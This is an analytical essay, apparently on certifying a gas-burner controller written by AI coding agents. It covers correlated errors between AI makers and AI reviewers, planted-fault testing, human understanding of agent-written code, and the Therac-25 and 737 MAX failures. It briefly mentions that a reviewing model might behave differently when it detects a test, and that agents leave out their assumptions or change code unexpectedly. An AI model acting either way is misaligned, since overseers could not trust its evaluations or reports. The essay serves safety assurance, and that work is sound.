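Suppose the burner's design has 200 places where a mistake would be dangerous. At each one, the maker makes a mistake with probability p, and the checker would miss it with the same probability p. If the two events are independent, the probability of an undetected mistake at each place is p².

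If they tend to happen together, their correlation r is above zero. For two events that each have probability p,

r = (P − p²) / (p(1 − p))

where P is the probability that both happen. Solving for P gives the joint miss rate:

P = p² + r·p·(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, the maker makes about 20 mistakes, and the results are:

| Correlation r | Joint miss rate | Mistakes left at the 200 places | Share of the maker's mistakes that the checker misses |
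|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | About 4 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11 | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 100% |

Better models don't remove the problem. If p falls from 10% to 1% and r stays at 0.5, the joint miss rate falls to about 0.5%, which is half the maker's own error rate. If the errors were independent, it would fall to 0.01%. Dividing the formula by p gives the share of the maker's mistakes that the checker misses, p + r(1 − p), which can't fall below r however good the two models become.

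### Shared errors among people

Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment is the classic evidence that r is above zero for people. In it, 27 versions of one program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers were students at two universities who worked from the same specification without communicating. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. All 27 had passed 200 acceptance tests before the experiment compared their failures. Later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

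Human reviewers' errors have never been fully independent, so anyone who rejects AI reviewers because their errors are correlated has to argue that the correlation is worse than it is among people.

### Shared errors among models

#### The 1986 experiment with agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those then ran on a million cases without failing. At least two programs failed in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

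When Ron and colleagues analysed the languages separately, the Python, Rust and Pascal programs each had 419 such cases. The identical counts suggest that a single shared fault caused nearly all of them. The most common fault involved a rule about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle may also contain them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle with a radius of 5 can contain them. An agent that makes this mistake when writing a program would probably also accept it when reviewing one.

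Combining programs still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues used the majority output from every possible group of three, the average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million cases. They call this the strongest evidence so far that the technique is useful with coding agents. The averages somewhat overstate the benefit, because one program failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures. The other 47 averaged about 173, so outvoting that one program produced much of the improvement.

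#### A larger test on contest problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They calculated how much a majority vote would improve reliability if errors were independent, then measured how much of that improvement actual votes achieved. Voting among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of it, and voting among three from a mixture of models achieved 44%. Using five programs instead of three made no real difference, and neither did varying the prompt. Telling a second copy of the same model to act as a sceptical reviewer may therefore not change much.

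The errors overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as those of the largest permitted size. On these inputs, 72% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than they would by chance, compared with 66% on ordinary inputs. For the burner, unusual inputs include a flickering flame or a restart halfway through ignition, when a shared error would be most dangerous.

#### Models that mark other models' answers

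Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether 71 models gave the same wrong answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a second comparison, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

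Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite, that stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. The two studies measured different things, since a program can fail a test in many ways while a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. Neither study establishes whether the newest models' errors are more or less correlated than those of the models tested.

Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges by using one model's answers to mark the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer correct whenever it had given the same one. It often overrated models from its own company the most. Earlier studies had reported that models favour their own output, but shared errors alone can lead a judge to overrate a related model. A reviewer from the same supplier as the burner's agents would probably overrate them for that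 reason. The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, so a company that used a cheap model to review an expensive one would probably get many false alarms.

None of these studies measured r for a model that reviews another model's code for safety faults. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. Putting those figures into the formula would be a mistake. An error in that study is the forecast minus the outcome, so two models that answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

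### What could earn an AI reviewer credit

*Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) is a presentation by a company that sells AI tools for this work. It describes qualifying language models under the aviation rules for tools as infeasible for now, and recommends tracking everything the models generate and whether somebody has reviewed it. An assessor who wanted to give an AI review more weight than that would need evidence about that particular AI reviewer. Supporters of AI review suggest four main ways to provide this evidence.

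#### Models from different families

Using another supplier's model is the simplest option, and the results on the contest problems suggest that it helps. But mixing models brought less than half the improvement that independent errors would have, so the assessor can't assume that r is near zero just because the suppliers differ. The burner company would have to measure the overlap in the two models' errors on faults like its own, using the exact versions of both models, and repeat the measurement whenever either supplier replaced its model.

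#### Different inputs

A checker that starts from the maker's work can repeat the maker's mistakes. In an example from Seres, a language model writes a test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected temperature by calling the function it is testing, so it can never fail.

The burner's reviewer could work from the safety requirements and the code, without the maker's design notes, tests or explanations. A plausible explanation then couldn't persuade it, but both models would still read the same requirements. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to parts of the specification that were especially hard or ambiguous. If the burner's requirements don't specify when the one-second limit starts, both models may well make the same guess.

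Someone who knows burners could write the requirements a second time, as tables like those used at Darlington, and give them only to the reviewer. Any disagreement between the tables and the code would point to a mistake in one or the other. The assessor would need a record of everything each model had seen, and evidence that whoever wrote the tables had not copied the original wording into them.

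#### Planted faults

The company could also measure the reviewer directly by planting known faults in the code and counting how many the reviewer finds. Nogueira and colleagues checked their own tests this way, using a mutation tool to change the program, and the tests detected 86% of the changes on average. The true miss rate was lower than 14%, because some of the changes didn't alter the program's behavior.

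If a reviewer finds all n planted faults, the company can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below m, provided that

(1 − m)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

To support a claim, at 95% confidence, that it misses less than 5% of faults, a reviewer has to catch 59 out of 59. A claim of less than 1% requires catching 299 out of 299. If the reviewer misses three out of 60, the best estimate of its miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could be as high as 12%.

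The planted faults have to resemble real ones. A misunderstanding about when a time limit starts is harder to plant and to find than a swap of "less than" for "more than", which is easy to automate and probably easy to spot. The model under test shouldn't generate the faults, because it would tend to produce ones it can detect. The company should also hide the faults among ordinary reviews, in case the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

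Even a perfect set of planted faults measures only p. To estimate r, the company needs real mistakes by the maker's agents that were caught without the reviewer, for example in a trial on a real burner. It can then give the reviewer the uncorrected code. Suppose the reviewer misses 10% of the planted faults and 55% of the agents' own mistakes. The second figure equals p + r(1 − p), so r is (0.55 − 0.1)/0.9, or 0.5.

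This is the most useful evidence a company could offer, but neither NVIDIA nor Tetteh and colleagues report it in their published designs. A single project may have too few known mistakes for a reliable estimate, although a supplier could pool them from many customers. The sample also can't include mistakes that nobody has found yet, which are the ones most likely to get past every checker.

#### Human audits of samples

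A person could check a random sample of the functions the reviewer has approved. Suppose someone checks 57 of the 800 functions in the burner controller and finds no faults. If 40 of the 800 were faulty, a sample of that size would include at least one about 95% of the time, so the true number is probably lower. Lowering that limit to eight would require checking about 250 functions, nearly a third of the code. Because a single faulty function can leave the gas on, such an audit is better evidence of the reviewer's reliability than of the controller's safety.

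The assessor should choose the sample after the agents have finished, so that nobody knows which functions will get extra attention. The auditor should examine the sampled functions before seeing the model's verdict, since people may look less carefully at something that an AI has already approved. The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every fault in the sample. The assessor can test that assumption by planting faults for the auditor too.

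## How much one engineer can understand of what agents write

An auditor who samples 57 of the burner's 800 functions has to read about 2,850 lines of code. Researchers have measured how fast people can usefully read code and how much they miss. They have also recently begun to measure how well people know code that an AI wrote for them. These measurements give a rough idea of whether the burner's engineer could know the whole controller.

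### Reading 40,000 lines

The classic reading rates come from IBM, where Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) told teams to plan on inspecting 150 lines of systems code an hour. At that rate, one reader needs about 267 hours for the burner controller's 40,000 lines. Teams found fewer errors after two hours, so Fagan advised stopping each session by then and considered two sessions a day acceptable. On that schedule, reading the controller once would take 67 working days, or about three months. Fagan's inspectors also prepared alone beforehand, at 125 lines an hour, which would add 320 hours.

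Fagan called these rates conservative. The insurer Aetna inspected a business program at 539 lines an hour, and the design and code inspections together still caught 82% of the errors eventually found. Inspecting the burner's code at that speed would take 74 hours, but shutdown code, with its timing and shared data, is probably more like IBM's systems code.

Careful reading also misses a lot. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, whose developers had reviewed their own work. Code reviews were effective at 200 lines an hour or less, catching more than half of the defects. The burner's engineer could spend 200 hours reading and still miss nearly half of the faults.

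All of this assumes the agents change nothing. Fagan wanted a team to reinspect everything if rework had affected more than 5% of the material. For the burner's code, 5% is 2,000 lines, which agents could rewrite in an afternoon. An engineer who reads for four hours a day can keep up with about 600 changed lines in that time, while doing little else.

The same arithmetic favours containment. The engineer could read a 3,000-line flame-loss function in a week and the 600-line monitor in a day.

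### How people review agents' changes

People often don't review agents' code when they don't have to. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had submitted to popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review, and agents alone reviewed more than half of the rest. People took part in recorded reviews of only 16% of all the pull requests, although some may have looked at the code without commenting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites similar findings by Duma and colleagues, who noted that the people involved were often steering the agent rather than reviewing its code independently.

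A certified project has to keep review records, so its percentages would look much better. Its reviewers would still have trouble knowing how far to trust an agent's code. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) identified this problem in workshops with 17 practitioners. When the participants voted on which problems were dangerous in reviewing agents' changes across several files, trust received 12 of the 17 votes. An agent presents a routine line and a doubtful one with equal confidence, so reviewers can't tell where to look hardest. They end up either reading everything carefully, which takes months on a project like the burner, or guessing where the risk is.

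Heander and colleagues designed a review tool that gives an overview of a code change, ranks its files by risk, and then splits the change into small groups of related edits. In a survey of 43 practitioners, 63% expected the tool to reduce their effort. The respondents had only watched an animated demonstration, and nobody has tested whether reviewers find more faults with the tool.

#### What agents leave out

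The burner's engineer could read the agents' summaries instead of the code. The workshop participants complained that agents didn't state their assumptions, explain why they chose a solution or mention alternatives. One programmer in a separate experiment said agents would "change somewhere unexpected or even destroy the original functions". Another participant's agent added styling that the task didn't call for.

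Ordinary version control lists every line an agent changes, even if the agent's summary omits it, but it can't reveal an assumption the agent didn't report. If an agent assumes that the flame sensor responds instantly, the engineer will see the new code but may never learn that meeting the one-second limit now depends on the sensor's response time. Even if the company required agents to list their assumptions, the engineer would need to know the design fairly well to notice a missing one.

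### Experiments on understanding

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial through Anthropic's fellowship programme. They gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was widest on debugging questions. The paper calls the overall gap a 17% reduction, but it is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. Cohen's d was 0.738, meaning the averages differed by about three quarters of the typical spread in individual scores. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

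*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested what people knew about their own programs, which is closer to the burner engineer's situation than that quiz about a library. Fifty-four computer science students built a website for a variant of noughts and crosses. One group used an agent that edited the code directly. The other used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group built better websites in less time but did much worse on 12 questions about their own code (effect size d above 0.80).

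The agent group did worse on three of the four kinds of knowledge the questions covered. The exception was predicting how the website would behave if someone changed a given piece of code. This is part of the understanding certification requires, so the result is encouraging for the burner's engineer. But the students only had to predict the effect of changing a few lines in front of them, which is much easier than tracing a change through 800 functions.

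The students then had to extend their websites without the agent, and the two groups did about equally well. The agent group had better code to start from, which seems to have made up for knowing it less well. With agents, novices produced websites as accurate as the experts' but understood them less, so a good product is weak evidence of the competence of the person who directed the agents.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured something closer to reviewing. Each of their 35 participants wrote one short Java method alone, produced another with a chat model, and read only the task description for a third. The experimenters then planted four or five faults in each method and asked the participants to find them:

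| Origin of the code | Faults found | Adjusted time per fault | Wrong lines marked, as a share of all marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds | 2.4% |
| Written with a model | 80% | 41.6 seconds | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds | 12.7% |

Using the model seems worthwhile for tasks this small, since it saved ten minutes of programming per task and added only half a minute to the search for faults. But the burner's engineer hasn't read most of the controller, so the bottom row is the relevant one. Participants missed a third of the faults in a single short method, even with its description in front of them. Some expected the gap between their own code and the model's to grow on larger tasks.

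The participants' ratings of their own understanding predicted how quickly they found faults, so asking engineers how well they know a module is useful, but it isn't enough. More than half rated their understanding of the two methods they had produced as equal, and ten admitted that they had checked the model's code only superficially.

None of these experiments lasted more than a few hours, and all used models well behind those available at the end of 2026. Newer models might write code that is easier to understand, but they might also make so few visible mistakes that people have less reason to read it. The experiments also compared people just after they had finished their code, while an engineer may have to explain the burner controller years later.

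### The competence shadow

People who check a machine's output tend to accept it and to look less hard for what it missed, which psychologists call automation bias. According to a well-known review by Parasuraman and Manzey, it comes from how attention works and not simply from carelessness. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, applies the idea to hazard analysis. An AI's list of hazards may be correct in every entry and still do harm by narrowing what the engineer thinks about. Siddique describes four ways in which this happens and gives each an illustrative value, the fraction of the engineer's ability that remains. For the burner they might look like this:

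| Mechanism | Example | Fraction left |
|---|---|---|
| Framing: the AI's categories define what counts as a hazard | The list covers valves and sensors, so nobody thinks of carbon monoxide | 0.8 |
| Attention: checking the list leaves less time to look beyond it | The engineer spends seven hours in ten on checking | 0.3 |
| Confidence: people doubt a finding that the AI didn't make | The engineer drops a worry about leftover gas | 0.7 |
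| Time: managers see how fast the AI works and cut the schedule | The analysis gets 24 hours instead of 40 | 0.6 |

The fractions multiply because the engineer has to overcome all four obstacles to catch a missing hazard. The engineer has to think of the hazard, have time to look into it, and be confident enough to keep it on the list. The product of 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 is about 0.1, so the engineer is only about a tenth as likely as usual to find a hazard that the AI missed.

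Let h be the share of hazards that the engineer would find alone, a the share that the AI finds, and s the product of the four fractions. When the engineer reviews the AI's list, the share they find together is

Q = a + (1 − a) · s · h

Suppose the burner has 100 hazards, of which the engineer would find 85 alone and the AI finds 65. Without any shadow, the engineer would find 85% of the 35 that the AI missed, for a total of about 95. With s at 0.1, the engineer adds only three, for a total of 68, which is 17 fewer than the engineer would have found without the AI.

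Siddique says that nobody has measured these fractions in safety work. The example depends on them, but the general point holds for milder values. With the same h and a, the review does worse than the engineer alone whenever s is below about 0.67, and four losses of 10% each are enough to reduce s to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

The argument is more vulnerable to better AI. With s at 0.1, the AI would have to find about 84 of the 100 hazards for the review to match the engineer alone. (Siddique gives a threshold of 74, which doesn't follow from the paper's own formula.) If the AI found 90, the review would find more than the engineer alone, however strong the shadow was. But a company can't easily show that its AI finds 84% of a new system's hazards, because nobody has a complete list of them.

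#### Four ways to arrange the work

Reviewing an AI's draft is only one way to use AI in a hazard analysis. Siddique compares it with three others:

| Arrangement | Who does what | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | The AI writes the analysis and a person reviews it | 68% |
| Independent | Three people and the AI work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| Tool support | People do the analysis, and the AI formats and cross-references it | 84% |
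| Human first | A person does the analysis, the AI looks for gaps, and the person decides what to add | 90% |

These percentages are less comparable than they look. The independent arrangement has three analysts, and only its formula includes a penalty for blind spots that people and AI share. With one analyst, that arrangement would find 84%. The human-first figure of 90% assumes that the engineer has enough time. If managers cut that time by 40%, as in the serial case, and the engineer's share fell in proportion, the total would drop to about 67%.

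The ranking of the other three is therefore uncertain, but there is a good reason to avoid the serial arrangement. The AI can't influence a list that the engineer finishes before seeing the AI's. The burner project is serial throughout, since the agents draft everything and the engineer reviews it.

### Explanations on demand

Agents can also help people understand the code. The burner's engineer can ask an agent what happens if the flame fails during a restart, get an answer in seconds, and have the agent redraw the restart logic as a diagram. The engineer can usually ask an agent more of these questions than a human colleague would have the patience to answer. An engineer who used agents this way might know the controller better after a month than someone who had read the code without help.

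*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised their later scores on a test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they no longer had access to the assistant. However, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), apparently an account of the same trial, reports that people with AI access were more likely to break the rules on the first test.

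In Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers, the people in the AI group who scored best on the quiz had the assistant write the code and then worked to understand it. They averaged 86%, compared with 67% for the group without AI. People who used the assistant in the three ways that involved less thinking averaged between 24% and 39%. In other experiments, AI made little difference. Oertel and colleagues cite one by Alakmeh and colleagues, with 21 people, that found no major gap in comprehension.

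Other results point the opposite way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also covers a set of trials with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved immediate performance but worsened later work done without it, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In the website experiment, the students who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest average comprehension, at 64%, but there were only six of them, and they may have asked because they were already confused.

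In all these trials, participants chose how to use the AI, so the careful ones may already have been better at learning. To find out whether explanations help, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to ask for them and others to go without.

The company can guard against wrong explanations by requiring the engineer to predict what the controller will do and then run it on a simulator. If the agent says a failed restart closes both valves within a second, the simulator will show whether it does. This takes longer than reading the explanation, but it tests both the explanation and the engineer's understanding of it.

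### Replacements for the competence clauses

The competence clauses don't cover how the engineer worked with the agents or what the engineer knows about this controller. Setting requirements for the workflow and testing the engineer on the design could cover both.

#### Qualifying the workflow

Siddique argues that certifiers should qualify the workflow instead of the tool. If an AI produces a plausible but incomplete hazard list, the rules for tools don't count this as a malfunction, even though the list may stop the reviewer from finding the missing hazards. Whether the same AI helps or does harm can also depend on the workflow, so a certificate for the AI alone would leave out the most important factor.

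Siddique suggests that assessors ask which arrangement the team used for each activity, whether the AI was good enough for that arrangement, and which safety claims came from the AI and were only lightly edited by a person. Assessors won't find the answers in the finished documents.

On the burner project, the simplest workflow rule would be to finish the human hazard analysis before any agent produces one. The furnace experts would hold their workshop and lock a dated list of hazards before the agents looked for gaps. The assessor could then compare the two lists to see what the experts and the agents each contributed. The safety plan would also have to specify how many hours the workshop gets, since managers who have seen an agent produce a hazard list in minutes may not want to pay for a week of meetings.

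A company that preferred to have people review an AI's draft could test whether its reviewers still think for themselves. It could take an old project with well-known hazards and remove ten of them from an AI's list. Some engineers would review that list, and others would write their own from scratch in the same amount of time. If the second group found eight of the ten on average and the reviewers found three, then seeing the AI's list would have reduced the reviewers' ability to find the missing hazards to about 0.4 of the second group's, even without time pressure. Siddique has called for controlled studies like this.

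#### Examining the engineer on the design

The 2026 experiments also provide most of what an assessor would need to examine the burner's engineer. Balepur and colleagues had a language model write questions from each student's own code. Some were recall questions about which of two equivalent pieces of code the student's program contained, which matters little for safety. Questions about what a piece of code is for, and what would happen if it changed, are much more useful. To check that people couldn't guess the recall answers from the wording, the researchers gave 12 recall questions to two people who hadn't seen the code. The two scored 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

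*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) offers a marking scheme for spoken explanations. The researchers watched ten experienced developers use a coding agent on an unfamiliar web application, then asked them to explain what they had done and how the result worked. They graded the explanation of how it worked against the code each developer had submitted. Checking against the code matters for the burner because anyone who knows burners could give a sensible account of flame filters in general without knowing what this burner's filter does.

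One of the ten groups passed most of the tests but couldn't explain its solution, while another passed few but explained its solution well. In this small sample, the groups that most often asked the agent to check its work also spent the least time testing that work themselves. An assessor therefore can't infer what the engineer knows from the test results or from a long record of requests to "check this again".

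An examination for the burner could work like this:

1. The assessor picks functions from the safety-related code after the agents have finished, so the engineer can't prepare only those.
2. Without access to the agents, the engineer explains what each function does and which hazard it guards against.
3. The assessor proposes changes, such as a faster flame filter, and the engineer predicts the effects. They then run the changed version on a simulator to see who is right.
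4. The engineer looks for faults that the assessor has planted.

If the engineer predicted all 29 changes correctly, the assessor could be 95% confident that the engineer would predict at least 90% of similar changes correctly. At ten minutes per change, the test would take about five hours. The assessor would have to include changes that interact with ignition and restarts, because an engineer could predict 29 simple changes correctly from general programming knowledge.

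The result would apply only to the version the engineer had studied. Fagan's 5% rule could trigger another examination, though nobody has tested it for this purpose. A small change to the flame filter might justify one even if it fell below the 5% threshold.

Few engineers would pass a test on all 40,000 lines, given how long it takes to read them once. If the engineer failed, the company could move more of the code out of the safety-related part and repeat the test, until what remained was small enough for one person to know.

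## Which faults human understanding has caught or missed

The burner's engineer might need months to learn the controller well enough to pass such an examination. Certifiers should demand this only if people who understand a system catch faults that tests, proofs and rule checks miss. The evidence on whether they do is thin, and almost all of it comes from software that people wrote.

### Whether the standards work

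There isn't much evidence that the standards work as a whole. In the 2016 NASA paper *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway describe relying on them as an experiment, because developers build the software first and find out later whether it is safe. They call the experiment unplanned because people can't learn much from it without collecting the right data.

Airliners look like the best counterexample. In 2012, Holloway wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial aircraft accident to a software error. Software had also prevented accidents, with terrain warning systems nearly eliminating crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground.

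Graydon and Holloway nevertheless find the argument from history unconvincing. Careful developers may comply with the standard and write safe software without the standard making any difference. Several participants in the 2014 workshop behind the paper thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software if the standards disappeared.

The workshop also collected different ideas of what it would mean for a standard to "work". It might:

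- limit the uncertainty about how the software behaves
- make particular known mistakes less likely
- make developers more competent, or keep incompetent ones out
- give certifiers the leverage to insist on a safer design

Agents threaten the third of these most directly. If a standard works partly because only a capable organisation can produce everything it requires, it will work less well once agents can produce the same documents for anyone. Certifiers would keep their leverage as long as they can still tell which design is safer.

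Graydon and Holloway recommend combining defect records, surveys of assessors and experiments in which people search for planted faults, rather than relying on one decisive study. Companies are reluctant to release their records, and professionals are hard to recruit for experiments, so the two researchers suggest that employers lend staff as research subjects.

After Holloway made the statement about fatal accidents, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control function called MCAS responded to faulty sensor input. Prokop lists both among 55 software incidents in *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance*, but says that the software in all 55 arguably did exactly what its programmers told it to do.

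On that reading, Holloway's statement could still be literally true, because the fault was in what the designers wanted the software to do. But it would be much less reassuring, because DO-178C assumes that someone has already put everything needed for safety into the requirements, and no one had done that for MCAS.

### Where dangerous faults begin

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, studied 87 software errors from the Voyager spacecraft and 122 from Galileo, all with potentially significant or catastrophic effects. The projects found these errors late, during integration and system testing. Lutz traced each program fault to the human mistake behind it, and then to the process weakness that made the mistake more likely.

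In about half of the faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo), a function existed but behaved wrongly. In others, an operation was missing, often a check that an input was reasonable, or a condition or limit had the wrong value. All these faults arose mainly because developers had failed to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of the safety-related errors of this type, a requirement was missing. Errors that did not affect safety came more often from the design phase.

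Faults at the interfaces between components instead came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and rarely from poor communication within a team. Lutz therefore recommended informal contact between teams, so that people responsible for different parts of a system would still discuss it together. The burner project has no separate software team, which removes one gap between teams, but its engineer is now the only link between the people who know the furnace and the agents that write the code.

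The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found a similar pattern in industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of 34 incidents as percentages, which correspond to these numbers:

| Where the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
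| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

In HSE's *Out of control* (2003), specification and later changes account for 22 of the 34 incidents. To get these right, somebody has to know what the plant needs and predict what a change would do to it. Design and implementation, the stage that code reviews cover, accounts for only five. The analysis dates from the 1995 edition, and HSE kept it on the grounds that the findings still applied. The incidents may also be unrepresentative, because HSE wanted to show that straightforward precautions could have prevented them.

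Prokop's list covers 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, most of them involving spacecraft. Extra code could have prevented 22 of them (40%), and it was usually missing because nobody had foreseen the situation or written a requirement for it. Only ten (18%) were programming mistakes in the traditional sense. (The paper's abstract gives 16%, but its table lists ten.) Just one incident belongs to both groups, so better programming alone would have prevented few of the failures caused by missing code.

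In 2007, F-22 fighters lost navigation and communications when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop wonders whether someone should have written a requirement about the date line, or whether a realistic test would have been a better way to find the fault. Such a test doesn't require anyone to understand the code, but someone has to realise that the aircraft will cross the date line.

#### What accident records leave out

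These figures come from accident records, which contain only the faults that got past everyone, including people who knew the systems. They don't show how many faults those people caught. Suppose a project starts with 100 missing requirements and 100 coding mistakes. People who know the system notice 90 of the missing requirements, and tests catch 98 of the coding mistakes. Ten missing requirements and two coding mistakes remain to cause accidents, which makes the people look ineffective. Without them, all 100 missing requirements would remain if the tests found none.

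Part of this problem doesn't apply to the errors Lutz studied, because the projects found them before they could do harm. But the projects found them in testing, after any reviews had taken place, so we can tell that earlier work missed these errors but not how many similar ones reviewers had already removed.

Accident reports often can't establish whether anybody understood the software. In a study of spacecraft accidents, Leveson found that several reports implicated the software but never investigated how people had developed it.

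No one can know all the requirements by the time a system is certified. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, found that teams working on complicated embedded systems continue to discover requirements after the systems go into use. An engineer who fully understood a burner when it was assessed might still discover an important requirement during its first winter in service.

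### Experiments with reviewers

Researchers can measure detection more directly by planting faults. In an experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people found more of the faults in code they had written than in code they had never seen, which suggests that familiarity helps.

But that result doesn't show whether readers catch faults that tests would miss, because a simple test might also have caught many of the faults planted in such short methods. A better experiment would plant coding mistakes, wrong requirements and unintended interactions in a finished controller. There would then be three separate searches for them, one by the controller's builders, one by competent outsiders, and one using a full set of tests and analysis tools. Faults that only the builders found would be the best measure of what understanding adds.

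Such an experiment would be hard to run. Graydon and Holloway warn that volunteers can rarely spare enough time for a full-scale task, and that sceptics can always object that their own software differs from the sample.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses, some fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987. One person had written the software in assembly language over several years, starting from an older machine's code, with very little documentation. The programmer left AECL in 1986. In a later lawsuit, none of the AECL employees questioned could describe the programmer's education or experience.

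In its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, AECL left out software errors because it assumed extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent hardware to stop the beam if something was set wrongly. AECL relied more on software for the Therac-25 and did not duplicate all of that hardware.

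The machine could deliver electrons or X-rays. In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. This is how the program went wrong:

1. It had begun setting several magnets for the first entry, which took about eight seconds.
2. It checked for corrections while waiting for the first magnet, then cleared the flag that made it check. It therefore missed a correction made while it was setting the others.
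3. Another part of the program used the corrected entry and moved the equipment for electron treatment into place.
4. The machine then fired a beam at the current for X-rays, about 100 times higher than for electrons, without spreading it.

The patient died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but couldn't reproduce the error, and one reportedly said an overdose was impossible. Three weeks after the first accident, the same thing happened to a second patient. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator, who remembered every keystroke. They practised until they could trigger the error at will, and found it depended on how fast the operator edited the entry.

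They did this without the source code, which AECL refused to give to users. They succeeded because they knew how people used the machine. Another physicist, in Chicago, later found that the same error had been blowing fuses on a Therac-20 whenever new students practised on it. No patient was harmed, because the hardware blocked the beam.

The programmer presumably knew the code well, but that knowledge neither prevented the error nor helped anyone else find it. AECL's staff were also overconfident. After an earlier overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, they blamed a faulty switch, changed the design and claimed that the new one was at least 100,000 times safer, even though they admitted they couldn't be sure what had caused the accident. An examiner who questioned AECL's engineers then might have heard a fluent but wrong explanation.

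There was no independent review until very late. When users raised the matter in 1987, AECL's quality manager said independent evaluation "might not be possible". The manager also claimed two outside experts had reviewed the software, but couldn't name them.

AECL eventually hired a consultant to inspect the code for the most dangerous functions. The consultant found no path through the beam scanning and energy selection code that would make it act wrongly, but couldn't be highly confident in its reliability because the code was complex and time was limited. AECL therefore added hardware interlocks to contain faults in either function.

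### The 737 MAX

MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably close to a stall. In its later review, the FAA (2022) listed three safety issues with the original MCAS:

- It relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.
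- It could reset and repeat its command.
- It had too much authority over the stabiliser.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined how the 737 MAX had been certified. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as one complete function in the documents it submitted. Many were revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among several. The certification plans and the preliminary safety assessment still omitted the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

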